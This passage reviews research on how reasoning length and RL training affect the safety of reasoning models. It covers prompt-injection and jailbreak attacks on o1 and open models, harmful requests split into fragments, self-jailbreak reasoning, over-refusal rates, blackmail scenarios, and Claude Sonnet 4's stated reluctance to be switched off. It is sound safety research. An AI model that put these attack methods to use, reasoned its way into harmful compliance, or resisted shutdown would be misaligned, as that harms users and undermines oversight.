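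They also trained a model with a reward that depended only on length. In simulated preference tests on WebGPT, its answers averaged 118 tokens and beat the original model's 56% of the time. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave longer answers, at 141 tokens, but these won only 48% of the time. Rewarding length had evidently changed the answers in other ways. The same caution applies to length-penalized runs of reasoning models because, as Nohara and colleagues note, each point on the curve is a different policy. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond What Seems Necessary* that a larger token budget during RL could keep improving accuracy on unfamiliar mathematics topics after accuracy on familiar ones had levelled off. They attribute this to a change in the solution that the model learns.

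Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, used regression instead of buckets. AlpacaEval asks a language model to compare a chatbot's answers with a baseline's on 805 instructions, and the judge tends to prefer longer answers. They modelled the probability of a win as

$$\Pr(\text{win}) = \sigma(\text{model} + \text{length difference} + \text{instruction difficulty}),$$

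where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and then set the length term to zero. This estimates how often the chatbot would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

Before the adjustment, asking a version of GPT-4 to be concise or detailed moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%; afterwards, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. Length still had some effect in later tests. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved the adjusted win rate of a small Llama model from 23% to 29% by changing the requested length.

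Regression can also give estimates for lengths at which a model has produced almost no usable answers. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters but kept the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The true win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to shortness and estimated 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length term reduced the estimate to 12.2%. A safety test would have the same problem with a checkpoint whose reasoning is nearly always short.

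Adjusting for length can reverse a result. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) traced how a model's internal state moves as it writes. They measured how direct the path was by dividing the distance between its ends by the distance travelled. Before any adjustment for length, harder problems went with less direct paths, but longer paths are almost automatically less direct. Once they removed the part of directness that length predicted, harder problems went with more direct paths. On programming problems, the adjusted correlation between difficulty and directness had a median of +0.41 in reasoning models and −0.04 in comparable conventional ones, so the two kinds of model differed in more than length. Five of the six reasoning models had learned from written examples without RL, so the difference can't be attributed to RL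 in particular.

### Giving one model's reasoning to another

If two checkpoints answer from the same chain of thought, any difference in behaviour comes from how each checkpoint uses it, not from its length or wording. An experimenter can have each checkpoint write a chain of thought, then have both checkpoints answer from each one. This separates the part of the policy effect that comes through the content of the reasoning from the part that arises in the final answer.

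The method works best when the models are closely related. *CoT-X* (2025) found that reasoning transferred better within a model family than between families, and better from DeepSeek-R1 models to Qwen3 models than the other way round. Transfer should be even easier between two checkpoints from one training run.

A model's answer may also not depend on the reasoning it is given. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models given altered reasoning still reached the right answer on easy tasks, but on hard tasks their answers followed the written reasoning even when it was wrong. Swapping the reasoning may therefore change the answer on a hard prompt even if it makes no difference on an easy one.

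*Thought Branches* (2025) found a related problem in scenarios where a model could choose to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Inserting sentences written by people or other models barely changed how often the model did either. Replacing a sentence with one that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The inserted sentences often clashed with the surrounding reasoning, and the model ignored or soon overrode them. Inserting outside text can therefore make the chain of thought seem less influential than it is. Resampling avoids the clash, but the model then writes a new continuation, so the experimenter no longer controls the length.

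## Refusals and resistance to attack

Safety tests can measure a model's attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts it complies with, and its over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless prompts it refuses. If longer reasoning helps a model tell the two kinds of prompt apart, both rates should fall. If it only makes the model more cautious or more compliant, one rate should fall while the other rises. Many experiments measure only attack success, so their results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

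### Longer reasoning in o1

The main evidence that longer reasoning makes models safer comes from OpenAI. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked o1-preview and o1-mini at several levels of requested reasoning. They did not train the models to resist these attacks, and the weights stayed the same. The results therefore measure the effect of reasoning length, mixed with any effect of requesting more reasoning.

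Many of the tests used arithmetic or competition mathematics. Each prompt included a marked passage and an instruction to ignore it. The attacker used the passage to try to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the right answer plus one. In one attack, the passage held a long series of examples of the wrong behaviour. In another, a second language model made up to 25 attempts and learned from its failures. Stronger attacks worked better, but their success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. The success rate also fell to zero in most settings of a test where the attacker planted instructions in a web page.

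Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's content policies, without knowing which of five reasoning levels the model was using. They produced 20 successful prompts for each level, and the researchers tested each level on the 80 prompts that had worked against the other four.

| Requested reasoning level | Success of prompts written for other levels | Average attempts per successful attack |
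|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

Attackers needed twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, but levels 2 to 4 hardly differed. The success rates in the middle column may exaggerate the benefit of higher levels, because every prompt tried at the lowest level had already succeeded at a higher one, while every prompt tried at the highest level had succeeded only at a lower one and may have been weaker.

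Longer reasoning didn't help against every attack. An automated attacker that could reword requests for dangerous help succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and OpenAI's policies, because the reworded requests often had no obvious harmful purpose and the policies might allow answering them. But resistance to a fixed set of 35 published jailbreaks rose with longer reasoning.

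In some tests, attack success rose before it fell as the model reasoned more. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the right answer, for instance, the model had to solve the problem and then multiply the result by seven, which it failed to do with very little reasoning.

At every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the longest 5% of responses than on those of median length. The researchers suspect that the model had become stuck in unproductive loops in these long responses, and that the attack itself may have caused some of the loops. Requesting more reasoning was associated with fewer successful attacks, even though unusually long responses were associated with more. Gema and colleagues' counting questions showed a similar difference between requested reasoning and natural variation in length.

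An attacker can also try to make a model reason less. One such prompt greatly reduced o1-mini's reasoning and made it more vulnerable, but it had much less effect on o1-preview. Most of the other attacks did not shorten the reasoning.

Zaremba and colleagues argue that extra reasoning helps a model apply a rule it already knows to an unfamiliar case. It doesn't supply a missing rule or settle what a vague one means. That would explain why the gains were clearest on tasks with one right answer and an explicit instruction, and weakest on requests that even people find hard to classify.

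### Forced budgets on open models

Wu and colleagues ran similar tests on 12 open models, using budget forcing to control reasoning length. As the budget rose from 100 tokens to 16,000, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. It also kept a secret contained in its prompt about 80% of the time, up from 60%. However, the models' refusal rates on direct requests for harmful help barely changed. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of these requests at every budget.

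Truncation may account for part of the first two gains, because a model such as QwQ-32B has barely begun its usual reasoning after 100 tokens. Wu and colleagues credit the gains mainly to explicit rules in their prompts, such as an instruction not to follow any other instructions in the data. With more tokens, a model has more room to recall and apply the rule. Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are more ambiguous, which limits how much extra reasoning can help.

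These figures cover only the final answer. When the researchers checked the chain of thought for leaked secrets or harmful text, longer chains failed more often on all three tests. In the test with planted instructions, R1-Qwen-14B's chain of thought passed about 90% of the time at 100 tokens but less than 20% at 16,000. For harmful requests, pass rates fell by 20 to 40 percentage points across models.

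Some of this decline is almost automatic, because a longer text has more places for something to go wrong. If every token has at least a probability $p$ of being harmful, whatever came before it, then

$$\Pr(\text{harmful token within } L \text{ tokens}) \ge 1-(1-p)^L.$$

With $p = 0.0001$, the bound is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In practice the risk varies from token to token, and once a model's reasoning has firmly settled on refusal, further tokens may add almost none.

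The damage depends on what the attacker wants and who can see the reasoning. A secret leaked in the reasoning does harm if an attacker can read it. A planted instruction that the model considers and then rejects may do no harm, unless the model uses tools during its reasoning to act on the instruction before rejecting it.

### Harm that has to be inferred

Reasoning effort makes a large difference when the harm in a request is hard to see. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split 100 harmful requests into fragments, none of which stated the whole request. They then asked the model a neutral question that required it to combine the fragments. In some tests, they scattered the fragments through up to 64,000 tokens of unrelated text from books.

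Across 15 models, the average share of safe responses was at least 95% when the full request appeared in the text. When the models had to piece the request together from fragments, the average was between 40% and 60%, depending on the amount of text and the type of inference. The next table gives the share of safe responses to fragmented requests at each effort setting.

| Model and amount of unrelated text | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
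|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b, none | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| GPT-oss-120b, 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |
| GPT-oss-20b, 16,000 tokens | 7% | 60% | 76% |

GPT-oss-120b gained more from extra effort when it had 64,000 tokens of unrelated text to search than when it had none. (One printed average, 27.0% for GPT-oss-120b at low effort across three context lengths, can't be right if the two low-effort figures in the table are. Even a score of zero at the third length would give 28%.)

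Fu and colleagues also read GPT-oss-20b's chains of thought to see why it failed. At low effort, 72.7% of all its responses were unsafe because the model hadn't recognised the combined request as harmful, compared with 13.0% at high effort. Responses that gave a warning and then complied anyway fell less sharply, from 20.3% to 10.0%. The model had little trouble combining the fragments, since it reconstructed harmless requests of the same form at least 95% of the time.

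This is the best evidence that extra reasoning can improve safety by helping a model recognise harm, but Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the effort setting may also change the model's style or activate its safety training. They counted a response as unsafe only if the judge gave it the highest possible score for fulfilling the harmful request, so some partly harmful answers were counted as safe. They also didn't report over-refusal at each effort setting, and greater caution at high effort could account for some of the improvement.

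### Turning reasoning on and off

Hybrid models allow a larger change in reasoning length without any change in weights. In *SafeRBench*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3 models 1,128 harmful questions with thinking on and off. Thinking made the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and the largest (235 billion) riskier, but it made mid-sized models safer and more likely to refuse.

Gao and colleagues attribute the last result to excessive helpfulness, in which the model treats a harmful question as if it had a legitimate purpose. With thinking on, the largest model recognised harmful intent and then moved towards a safe response in 71% of cases, compared with 93% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The models may also differ in their training, so size may not be the cause.

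The June 2026 study *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* is more informative because it measures both kinds of error. The researchers tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-oss-20b on 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them jailbreaks, and 2,885 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. For each prompt, they generated 32 responses with thinking on and 32 with it off, and recorded whether most responses in each set were refusals.

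Between 70% and 97% of prompts had the same majority outcome with thinking on or off. Where the outcome changed, Qwen3-8B, Olmo and Phi tended to become more compliant with thinking on, so they answered more harmful prompts but refused fewer harmless ones. GPT-oss-20b moved in the opposite direction. None of the four improved on both harmful and harmless prompts, though Phi was a mild exception under a more lenient measure that counted small shifts.

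The two studies seem to disagree about Qwen3, because Gao and colleagues found that thinking made mid-sized models safer. The prompts may explain the difference. Thinking may help a model notice that a plain question is dangerous, but a jailbreak often gives the request a harmless-looking purpose, which the model can accept and elaborate on in its chain of thought.

In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were also much safer on jailbreak prompts with the chain of thought turned off. They then used decisions from a safe model, such as one with reasoning off, to train models to refuse harmful requests before reasoning. The success rate of one automated attack on the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 59.3% to zero. Because the training both changed the weights and removed the reasoning from refusals, the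 drop combines the effect of a changed policy with any effect of reasoning length.

Even on jailbreaks, then, the effect of more reasoning differs between model families. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-oss mostly became harder to attack, while several other models became more compliant. The cause may be what each family learned to do in its reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues reproduce an o1 chain of thought that opens with a reminder that the answer must comply with OpenAI's policies. Extra tokens can do more to protect a model with that habit than one that uses them to work out how to help.

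### Recognising harm and complying anyway

A model can also recognise a danger and then reason its way to a harmful answer, a pattern that Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call self-jailbreak in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*. They divided chains of thought into three steps, which were recognising a risk, analysing it and choosing a response. They ran 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, and found that the model had recognised the risk in nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed. For DeepSeek-R1, the share was 93.7%.

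In every model whose self-jailbreaks were classified, more than 55% followed from the idea that a warning would make a harmful answer acceptable. Another 37% to 41% relied on an invented innocent purpose for the request, such as education. The rest involved faulty logic, often in response to a complicated prompt.

GPT-oss-20b at low effort had mostly failed by missing the harm altogether instead. Extra reasoning can clearly help here, because the model may detect the danger on a second pass. It is less clearly useful when the model has already detected the danger and its reasoning is directed at finding a way to answer. This difference may explain some of the conflicting results, but the frequency of self-jailbreak doesn't show that reasoning caused the harmful answers. Mao and colleagues classified failures that occurred with reasoning on, and the same models might have answered those prompts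 without it.

### How early the outcome is settled

A chain of thought may discuss safety at length and still have little influence on whether the model refuses. To test this, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* recorded each model's internal state at the first token of its chain of thought and trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict from that state whether the final answer would be a refusal. Four safety classifiers voted on whether each answer was a refusal.

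The main measure of the probe's accuracy was AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen refusal a higher score than a randomly chosen compliant answer. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across the four models, the reported AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95, or from 0.90 to 0.97 with harmful and harmless prompts pooled. When the probe had to classify each case as a refusal or a compliant answer, its average accuracy over the two classes was between 76% and 88%. A second probe, given only the first word of the reasoning, scored between 0.50 and 0.60. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end, before the model had written anything.

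High probe accuracy at the first token doesn't prove that the outcome is already determined. A probe can detect information in a model's internal state whether or not the model uses it, and at the first token that state contains a lot of information about the prompt. The probe might be detecting how dangerous the prompt looks, which would predict refusal well even if the outcome were determined later.

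Even if a probe predicted the outcome perfectly, the reasoning could still be necessary. If a model reliably reasons its way to a refusal on one type of prompt, a probe can predict the refusal by recognising the type, even though the model would answer differently without the reasoning. For some models, turning thinking off did change the majority outcome on as many as 30% of prompts. To show that the early state determines the outcome, researchers would have to alter the state and see whether the answer changes.

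A second experiment cut each chain of thought off after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its length and generated eight final answers from each point. If $q$ is the share of the eight that are refusals, the measure of disagreement is the average of

$$4q(1-q),$$

which is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. A seven-to-one split gives 0.44, and eight coin flips would average 0.875. The models averaged less than 0.2 after only 20% of the reasoning, and less still later on. Most early cut-off points therefore led to nearly unanimous answers.

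The researchers conclude that later reasoning mostly continues in the direction already set. The disagreement measure alone doesn't establish this, because it compares answers from the same cut-off point. If a model always complied when cut off at 20% and always refused after its full reasoning, disagreement would be zero at both points even though the outcome had reversed. The overall error rates do rule out large-scale reversals in one direction. As the models used more of their reasoning, three tended to become more compliant and GPT-oss-20b more cautious. Forcing them to continue past their usual stopping point made little difference.

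A third experiment examined points where the reasoning switched direction, for example from raising a safety concern to planning an answer. The researchers took four chains of thought for each of 500 prompts and had three other models label every sentence. They then generated 100 final answers from just before each switch and 100 from just after it. This comparison can detect a reversal that the disagreement measure would miss.

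Only 15% to 34% of the chains of thought contained any such change. Between 71% and 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate, and about three-quarters occurred when at least 95% of the answers were already on one side. The significant effects were nearly always in the direction the text suggested. Models therefore do deliberate about safety in their reasoning, but rarely.

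Further RL may not make such deliberation more common. In all four models, the internal state differed most clearly between refusals and compliant answers at the start and end of the reasoning, and less clearly in the middle. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, which is Phi-4-Reasoning with additional RL on checkable problems, had the same pattern. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and the RL did not target safety. All the models in the study are open and of moderate size, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial ones.

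### Fewer harmful answers, more needless refusals

The same study tested methods that prompt or train a model to think more about safety. Some insert a reminder into the chain of thought, and others train the model on examples of safety reasoning, on preference data, or with RL. The table shows one method for each of three models.

| Model and method | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
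|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 86.9% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on its own safety reasoning (ThinkSafe) | 30.9% | 44.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, original | 70.6% | 21.2% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, safety reminder before its reasoning (SafePath) | 30.7% | 49.1% |
| GPT-oss-20b, original | 26.5% | 44.9% |
| GPT-oss-20b, trained on another model's safety reasoning (STAR-1) | 71.7% | 14.8% |

No method improved both rates for any of the four models. Qwen3-8B and Olmo look much safer in the middle column after thinking about safety, but both also began to refuse nearly half of the harmless prompts. Those prompts were chosen to look dangerous, so over-refusal in ordinary use would be lower.

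The results don't fully rule out that the methods improved the models' judgement. For Qwen3-8B with ThinkSafe, the average of the two error rates fell from about 46% to 38%. Greater caution alone could explain this fall, but the model may also have become slightly better at telling the prompts apart.

The reminders also reduced visible deliberation in most cases. With SafePath, Olmo changed sides 61% less often in its chains of thought, and changes that affected the answer fell by 85%. The reminder seems to have pushed the model towards refusing from the start, without making it weigh the request more carefully.

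### How training changes the effect of length

Training can change a model's safety a great deal with little change in response length. Mao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models on their own chains of thought after rewriting the steps that had led from a recognised risk to a harmful answer. For Qwen3-32B, average attack success on five tests fell from 39.8% to 6.1%, while response lengths on mathematics and science questions hardly changed. This is close to a direct measurement of how much a change in policy can matter. However, the length comparison doesn't cover harmful prompts, and the attack tests don't measure over-refusal. The training was also supervised fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show what RL on correct answers does.

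Training may also determine how much a model gains from extra computation. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) studied altered images, a kind of attack against which more reasoning had helped o1 only a little. The vision version of o1 misclassified 46% of one set of altered images, and 39% at the highest reasoning level OpenAI reported. McDonald's team suspected that a model must be able to interpret an attacked image before it can reason usefully about it.

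The experiment compared three versions of LLaVA, an open model that accepts images, with different amounts of adversarial training (training on attacked examples). Text added to the prompt told the model to trust a written description over the image, and the description was repeated to use more computation. The table shows the average number of steps an attacker's optimisation program needed to succeed.

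| Adversarial training | No added text | Description repeated five times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The extra text made the attack about 2.5 times as hard on the heavily trained model, but only 1.2 times as hard on the untrained one. This experiment lengthened the prompt, not the reasoning. When McDonald and colleagues asked the same models to reason before classifying 200 altered images, accuracy rose by 6.5 points without adversarial training, 9.5 with light training and 11 with heavy training. The gains are in the predicted order but close together. In a model built on GPT-oss-20b, thousands of reasoning tokens per image brought a significant gain only after the researchers had trained its image-processing component to resist attack.

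The length effect therefore depended on the weights, as in the second invented table of harmful compliance. All of this evidence concerns images and may not carry over to text jailbreaks.

In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) come closer to varying training and length together on harmful text, using L1, the model trained to reason for a requested number of tokens. They found that the 1.5-billion-parameter version was less safe than comparable models, and attribute this to training only on mathematics and science. They gave 1.5- and 8-billion-parameter versions another 300 steps of RL on safety prompts, rewarding safe responses instead of correct ones and keeping the reward term for meeting the length target.

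They then tested the models on 60 jailbreak prompts at target reasoning lengths of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. The new training made the models safer, and the trained models were safer at longer targets. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model accepts the same length targets, so comparing it with its retrained version at each target separates the effect of the policy from the effect of length far better than comparing two commercial models does.

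The measurements are weak. With one response to each of 60 prompts, a score of 40% has a standard error of about 6 points, so modest differences between lengths could be chance. Balaji and colleagues also used the same safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, to give the reward during training and to grade the test, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning to satisfy that classifier. They did not test harmless prompts, so the safer scores may again be partly due to needless refusals.

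## Inconsistent answers and statements about self-preservation

A model with a 50% refusal rate might always refuse the same half of the prompts, or it might refuse every prompt half of the time. Most safety tests report averages, which don't distinguish between these cases. Two related studies from 2025 and 2026 examined how consistent models' errors are and how models answer questions about being switched off. The results depend on how the researchers varied reasoning length, although people often summarise both studies as showing that longer reasoning makes models behave worse.

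### Error-incoherence

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They put each question to a model many times and split its average error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its individual answers scatter around that average. Statisticians usually apply this formula to many models trained with different random seeds. Here the weights stay the same, and the randomness comes from sampling and, in some tests, from changing the example questions in the prompt. For a set of questions $q_i$, error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

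$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{Error}(q_i)}.$$

The main results use a version based on KL divergence, but a simpler version based on the Brier score gave similar results. In the Brier version, each answer is a list with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. An answer's error is the squared distance between its list and the right answer's list. The table shows four invented sets of ten answers to a four-option question whose right answer is A.

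| Ten answers | Accuracy | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 B | 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 A, 6 B | 40% | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| 4 A, 2 B, 2 C, 2 D | 40% | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| 9 A, 1 B | 90% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The two middle rows have the same accuracy, but error-incoherence is higher when the wrong answers differ. The most accurate row has the highest error-incoherence. If a model is right with probability $a$ and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, the error is $2(1-a)$ and the variance is $2a(1-a)$, so error-incoherence equals accuracy. On a safety question with two options, a higher value in this version therefore means that the model gives the safe answer more often. Error-incoherence describes the kind of errors a model makes, so readers also need to know how many it makes.

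Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models of several sizes, with at least 30 samples per question unless they noted otherwise. For the science questions of GPQA, they used ten sets of example questions and took three samples with each. On SWE-bench, each model attempted 500 programming tasks 30 times, and the error was the share of unit tests that its code failed. The safety questions covered topics such as self-preservation and willingness to accept a change of goals.

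Nohara and colleagues had also measured how much answers vary, but they compared policies trained with different length penalties. Hägele and colleagues compared lengths within each model in three ways.

### Longer reasoning across and within questions

They first sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average and divided them into equal groups. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length on GPQA, on SWE-bench (where they counted actions instead of tokens) and on the safety questions. On GPQA, bias and variance both increased, but variance increased faster.

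The researchers point out that this comparison mixes length with difficulty, because accuracy was lower on the questions that drew longer reasoning. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions briefly. It always gets the same 95 right and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the other five, so its error-incoherence is zero. On hard questions it reasons for a long time and then guesses evenly among four options, which gives an error-incoherence of 50%. Its reasoning is long and its answers are scattered because it doesn't know the answers to the hard questions, so making it reason less wouldn't make it more consistent.

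Hägele and colleagues then split each question's samples at the median length to remove differences between questions. The longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence on both GPQA and SWE-bench, although accuracy was about the same in both halves.

Difficulty can't explain this result as easily, but samples that depart from the usual argument may end up both longer and more unusual. Suppose the shorter half of the samples for a question contains six right answers and four copies of one common mistake, and the longer half contains six right answers and four wrong ones spread over three options (two, one and one). Accuracy is 60% in both halves, but error-incoherence is 60% in the shorter half and 72.5% in the longer one. The departure from the usual argument would have caused both the extra length and the scatter in wrong answers. On GPQA, the example questions in the prompt also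 varied between samples, which may explain some of the difference.

### Larger reasoning budgets

The third comparison varied reasoning length through the developers' own controls, which were three effort settings for the OpenAI models and budgets from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens for Sonnet 4. On GPQA, larger budgets raised accuracy and slightly *reduced* error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Where both the errors and the share due to variance fell, the total variance probably fell too.

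This is the best of the three comparisons for estimating a length effect, although the setting may change more than length. The effect was in the opposite direction from the other two and much smaller than the difference between naturally long and short samples. Zaremba and colleagues found a similar contrast between requested and naturally long reasoning when they attacked o1.

Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget gives a model more chance to backtrack and correct mistakes. They couldn't test this directly on the commercial models because the developers don't publish how the budgets work. They could read Qwen3's reasoning, so they compared its error-incoherence with how often "Wait" appeared relative to length. They found no clear relation on GPQA, while on MMLU error-incoherence was higher when "Wait" appeared more often.

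Other ways of adding tokens can have different effects. *Does Thinking More always Help?*, which used budget forcing, attributed the harm from overthinking to more variable outputs, but averaging several separate answers reliably reduces variance. Hägele and colleagues drew 320 samples per question from o4-mini and averaged its stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. In the third row of the table, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 0.72 to 0.18 and error-incoherence from 60% to 27%. An agent that has already deleted a file can't use this method because it can't go back and try again.

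### Criticisms and replies

The paper drew several critical posts on the forum LessWrong. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), the user RobertM objected that the paper's definition of "incoherence" has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. By this definition, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent, while a very capable model with tiny errors could be highly incoherent. He also argued that the experiments provide almost no evidence about superintelligent systems, and that in most of them coherence stayed the same or improved with model size. But he did not dispute the finding on reasoning length, and wrote that the researchers could honestly have reported that incoherence rises with task length.

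In a reply on their behalf, the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and accepted that some of the writing overstated the implications. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence". Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post and revised it, but defended the paper, calling the relationship between task length and error-incoherence "extremely robust". That is a fair description of the correlation, but it doesn't establish that adding tokens makes errors less consistent, and the budget experiment mostly suggests otherwise.

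RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagreed about models that behave well during tests while secretly pursuing another goal. RobertM complained that the paper assumes such models don't exist. Sohl-Dickstein answered that they would fail consistently, so their failures would count as bias. This is true only if the model acts on its hidden goal during a test. If it behaves well throughout testing, the remaining errors could be ordinary mistakes with high variance.

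One commenter called the result trivial, since models make more mistakes on harder tasks. But more mistakes don't guarantee that variance makes up a larger share of the error, because hard questions could also lead a model into the same misconception every time, which would raise bias instead.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the comparison within questions. For many questions, a long plausible argument might justify more of the answer options than a short one could. Longer samples would then scatter more because of the questions, whichever model answered them. This alternative is reasonable but doesn't fit the budget result well. If length alone made more answers defensible, larger budgets should also have increased the scatter.

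*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes a way that reasoning length itself could cause incoherence. A model may notice a safety-relevant fact early on and lose track of it over thousands of tokens. The post distinguishes this from never looking for the fact, and from knowing it and acting badly anyway. It predicts that losing track explains most of the measured incoherence. Repeating the fact just before the model's decision would test this, because any failures that the reminder fixed would be cases of lost information. The post doesn't report such a test.

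### Statements about being switched off

Gema and colleagues published *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* in July 2025, and several of the same researchers later worked on *The Hot Mess of AI*. Besides the counting questions with distractions, Gema's team gave nine models 15 sets of questions about AI safety. One set, Survival Instinct, has 953 questions. In one, the user has developed a better assistant and decided to unplug the model, which must choose whether or not it is okay with that. The score is the share of answers that show no desire for self-preservation.

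The study used two main set-ups. In the controlled one, the prompt stated a token budget, added a phrase such as "think harder" or "ultrathink", and ordered the model to use all its thinking tokens. For OpenAI's models, the researchers used the low, medium and high settings. Where possible, they also tested models with reasoning switched off, and a separate prompt told the model not to think. In the natural set-up, the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning without mentioning a budget.

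The Survival Instinct results come from the controlled set-up. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned more, the share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed between 71% and 72% for DeepSeek R1.

Gema and colleagues focused on this task because its trends were clear, and with nine models and 15 tasks, a few trends will appear by chance. With 953 independent questions, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Sonnet 4's 13-point fall is therefore far too large to explain by chance, but by the same rough calculation, o3's 4-point rise is only about twice its standard error.

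Only Sonnet 4 declined consistently on Survival Instinct, and most results on the other safety tasks were flat or noisy. One exception was o3-mini, which with more reasoning became less aligned on questions about short-term rewards but more accepting of being switched off. Several models also scored lower on questions about accepting new training goals when reasoning was turned on, but longer reasoning made little further difference.

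Sonnet 4's explanations changed along with its choices. Without reasoning, it tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, it acknowledged a preference for continuing to operate but discussed the decision in practical terms, such as whether a system was still useful. With 16,384 tokens, it wrote more emotionally and at one point described "a deep reluctance" about losing the ability to interact and help. It often added that this preference might be simulated. These questionnaire answers don't show that the model would act to prevent a shutdown.

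Because the researchers set the budget, the fall can't be due only to responses running long when the model is confused. The instructions may still have contributed, since they became more insistent as the budget grew. An order to think very hard and use every token may itself encourage introspection when the question is about a model's feelings. Results from a gentler prompt, under which models needn't use the whole budget, would help separate the effect of the instructions from that of longer reasoning, but Gema and colleagues reported them only for their counting, prediction and logic tasks, not for the safety questions.

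On other tasks, changing the set-up could reverse the result. All nine models were less accurate in their longer natural responses to logic-grid puzzles, yet four of them, including Sonnet 4, became more accurate overall when the researchers requested more reasoning. But on the counting questions with distracting mathematics, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% in both set-ups. Longer reasoning can therefore reduce accuracy even when the model hasn't chosen the length, though this depends on the model and the task.

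Sonnet 4's lower score could also reflect less consistent answers. Its share of 47% is within two standard errors of an even split, which a model would produce if it picked between the two options at random. The model could also get this score by consistently objecting to being switched off in about half of the questions and accepting it in the rest. Sampling each question repeatedly at each budget would distinguish these cases. Hägele and colleagues show one question about disconnection on which Sonnet 4's answer changed between samples, but they picked it as one of the most variable in the set.

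Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several new generations. Even among these older models, the self-preservation result appeared in Sonnet 4 but not in o3 or R1, so it is a poor basis for predicting how a model released in late 2026 would answer.

### The amount of RL behind each model

Neither study varied the amount of RL. Both changed or measured reasoning length in finished models, so at best their results show how length affects a model with fixed weights. Comparing Sonnet 4 with o3 doesn't isolate the effect of RL either, because the two models differ in many other ways.

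Gema and colleagues suggest that current training may encourage flawed reasoning strategies that become more pronounced as reasoning gets longer, but they did not compare a model before and after that training. Hägele and colleagues come slightly closer by charting the accuracy of base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of Qwen3. The reasoning versions improved more with model size, which the researchers attribute to RL. But the base and instruction-tuned versions answered without writing any tokens, so the versions differed in reasoning length as well as training. The chart also doesn't cover error-incoherence.

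A direct test would be to ask several checkpoints from one RL run the same safety questions at several requested reasoning lengths, with enough samples per question to separate bias from variance.

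## Whether the reasoning stays readable to a monitor

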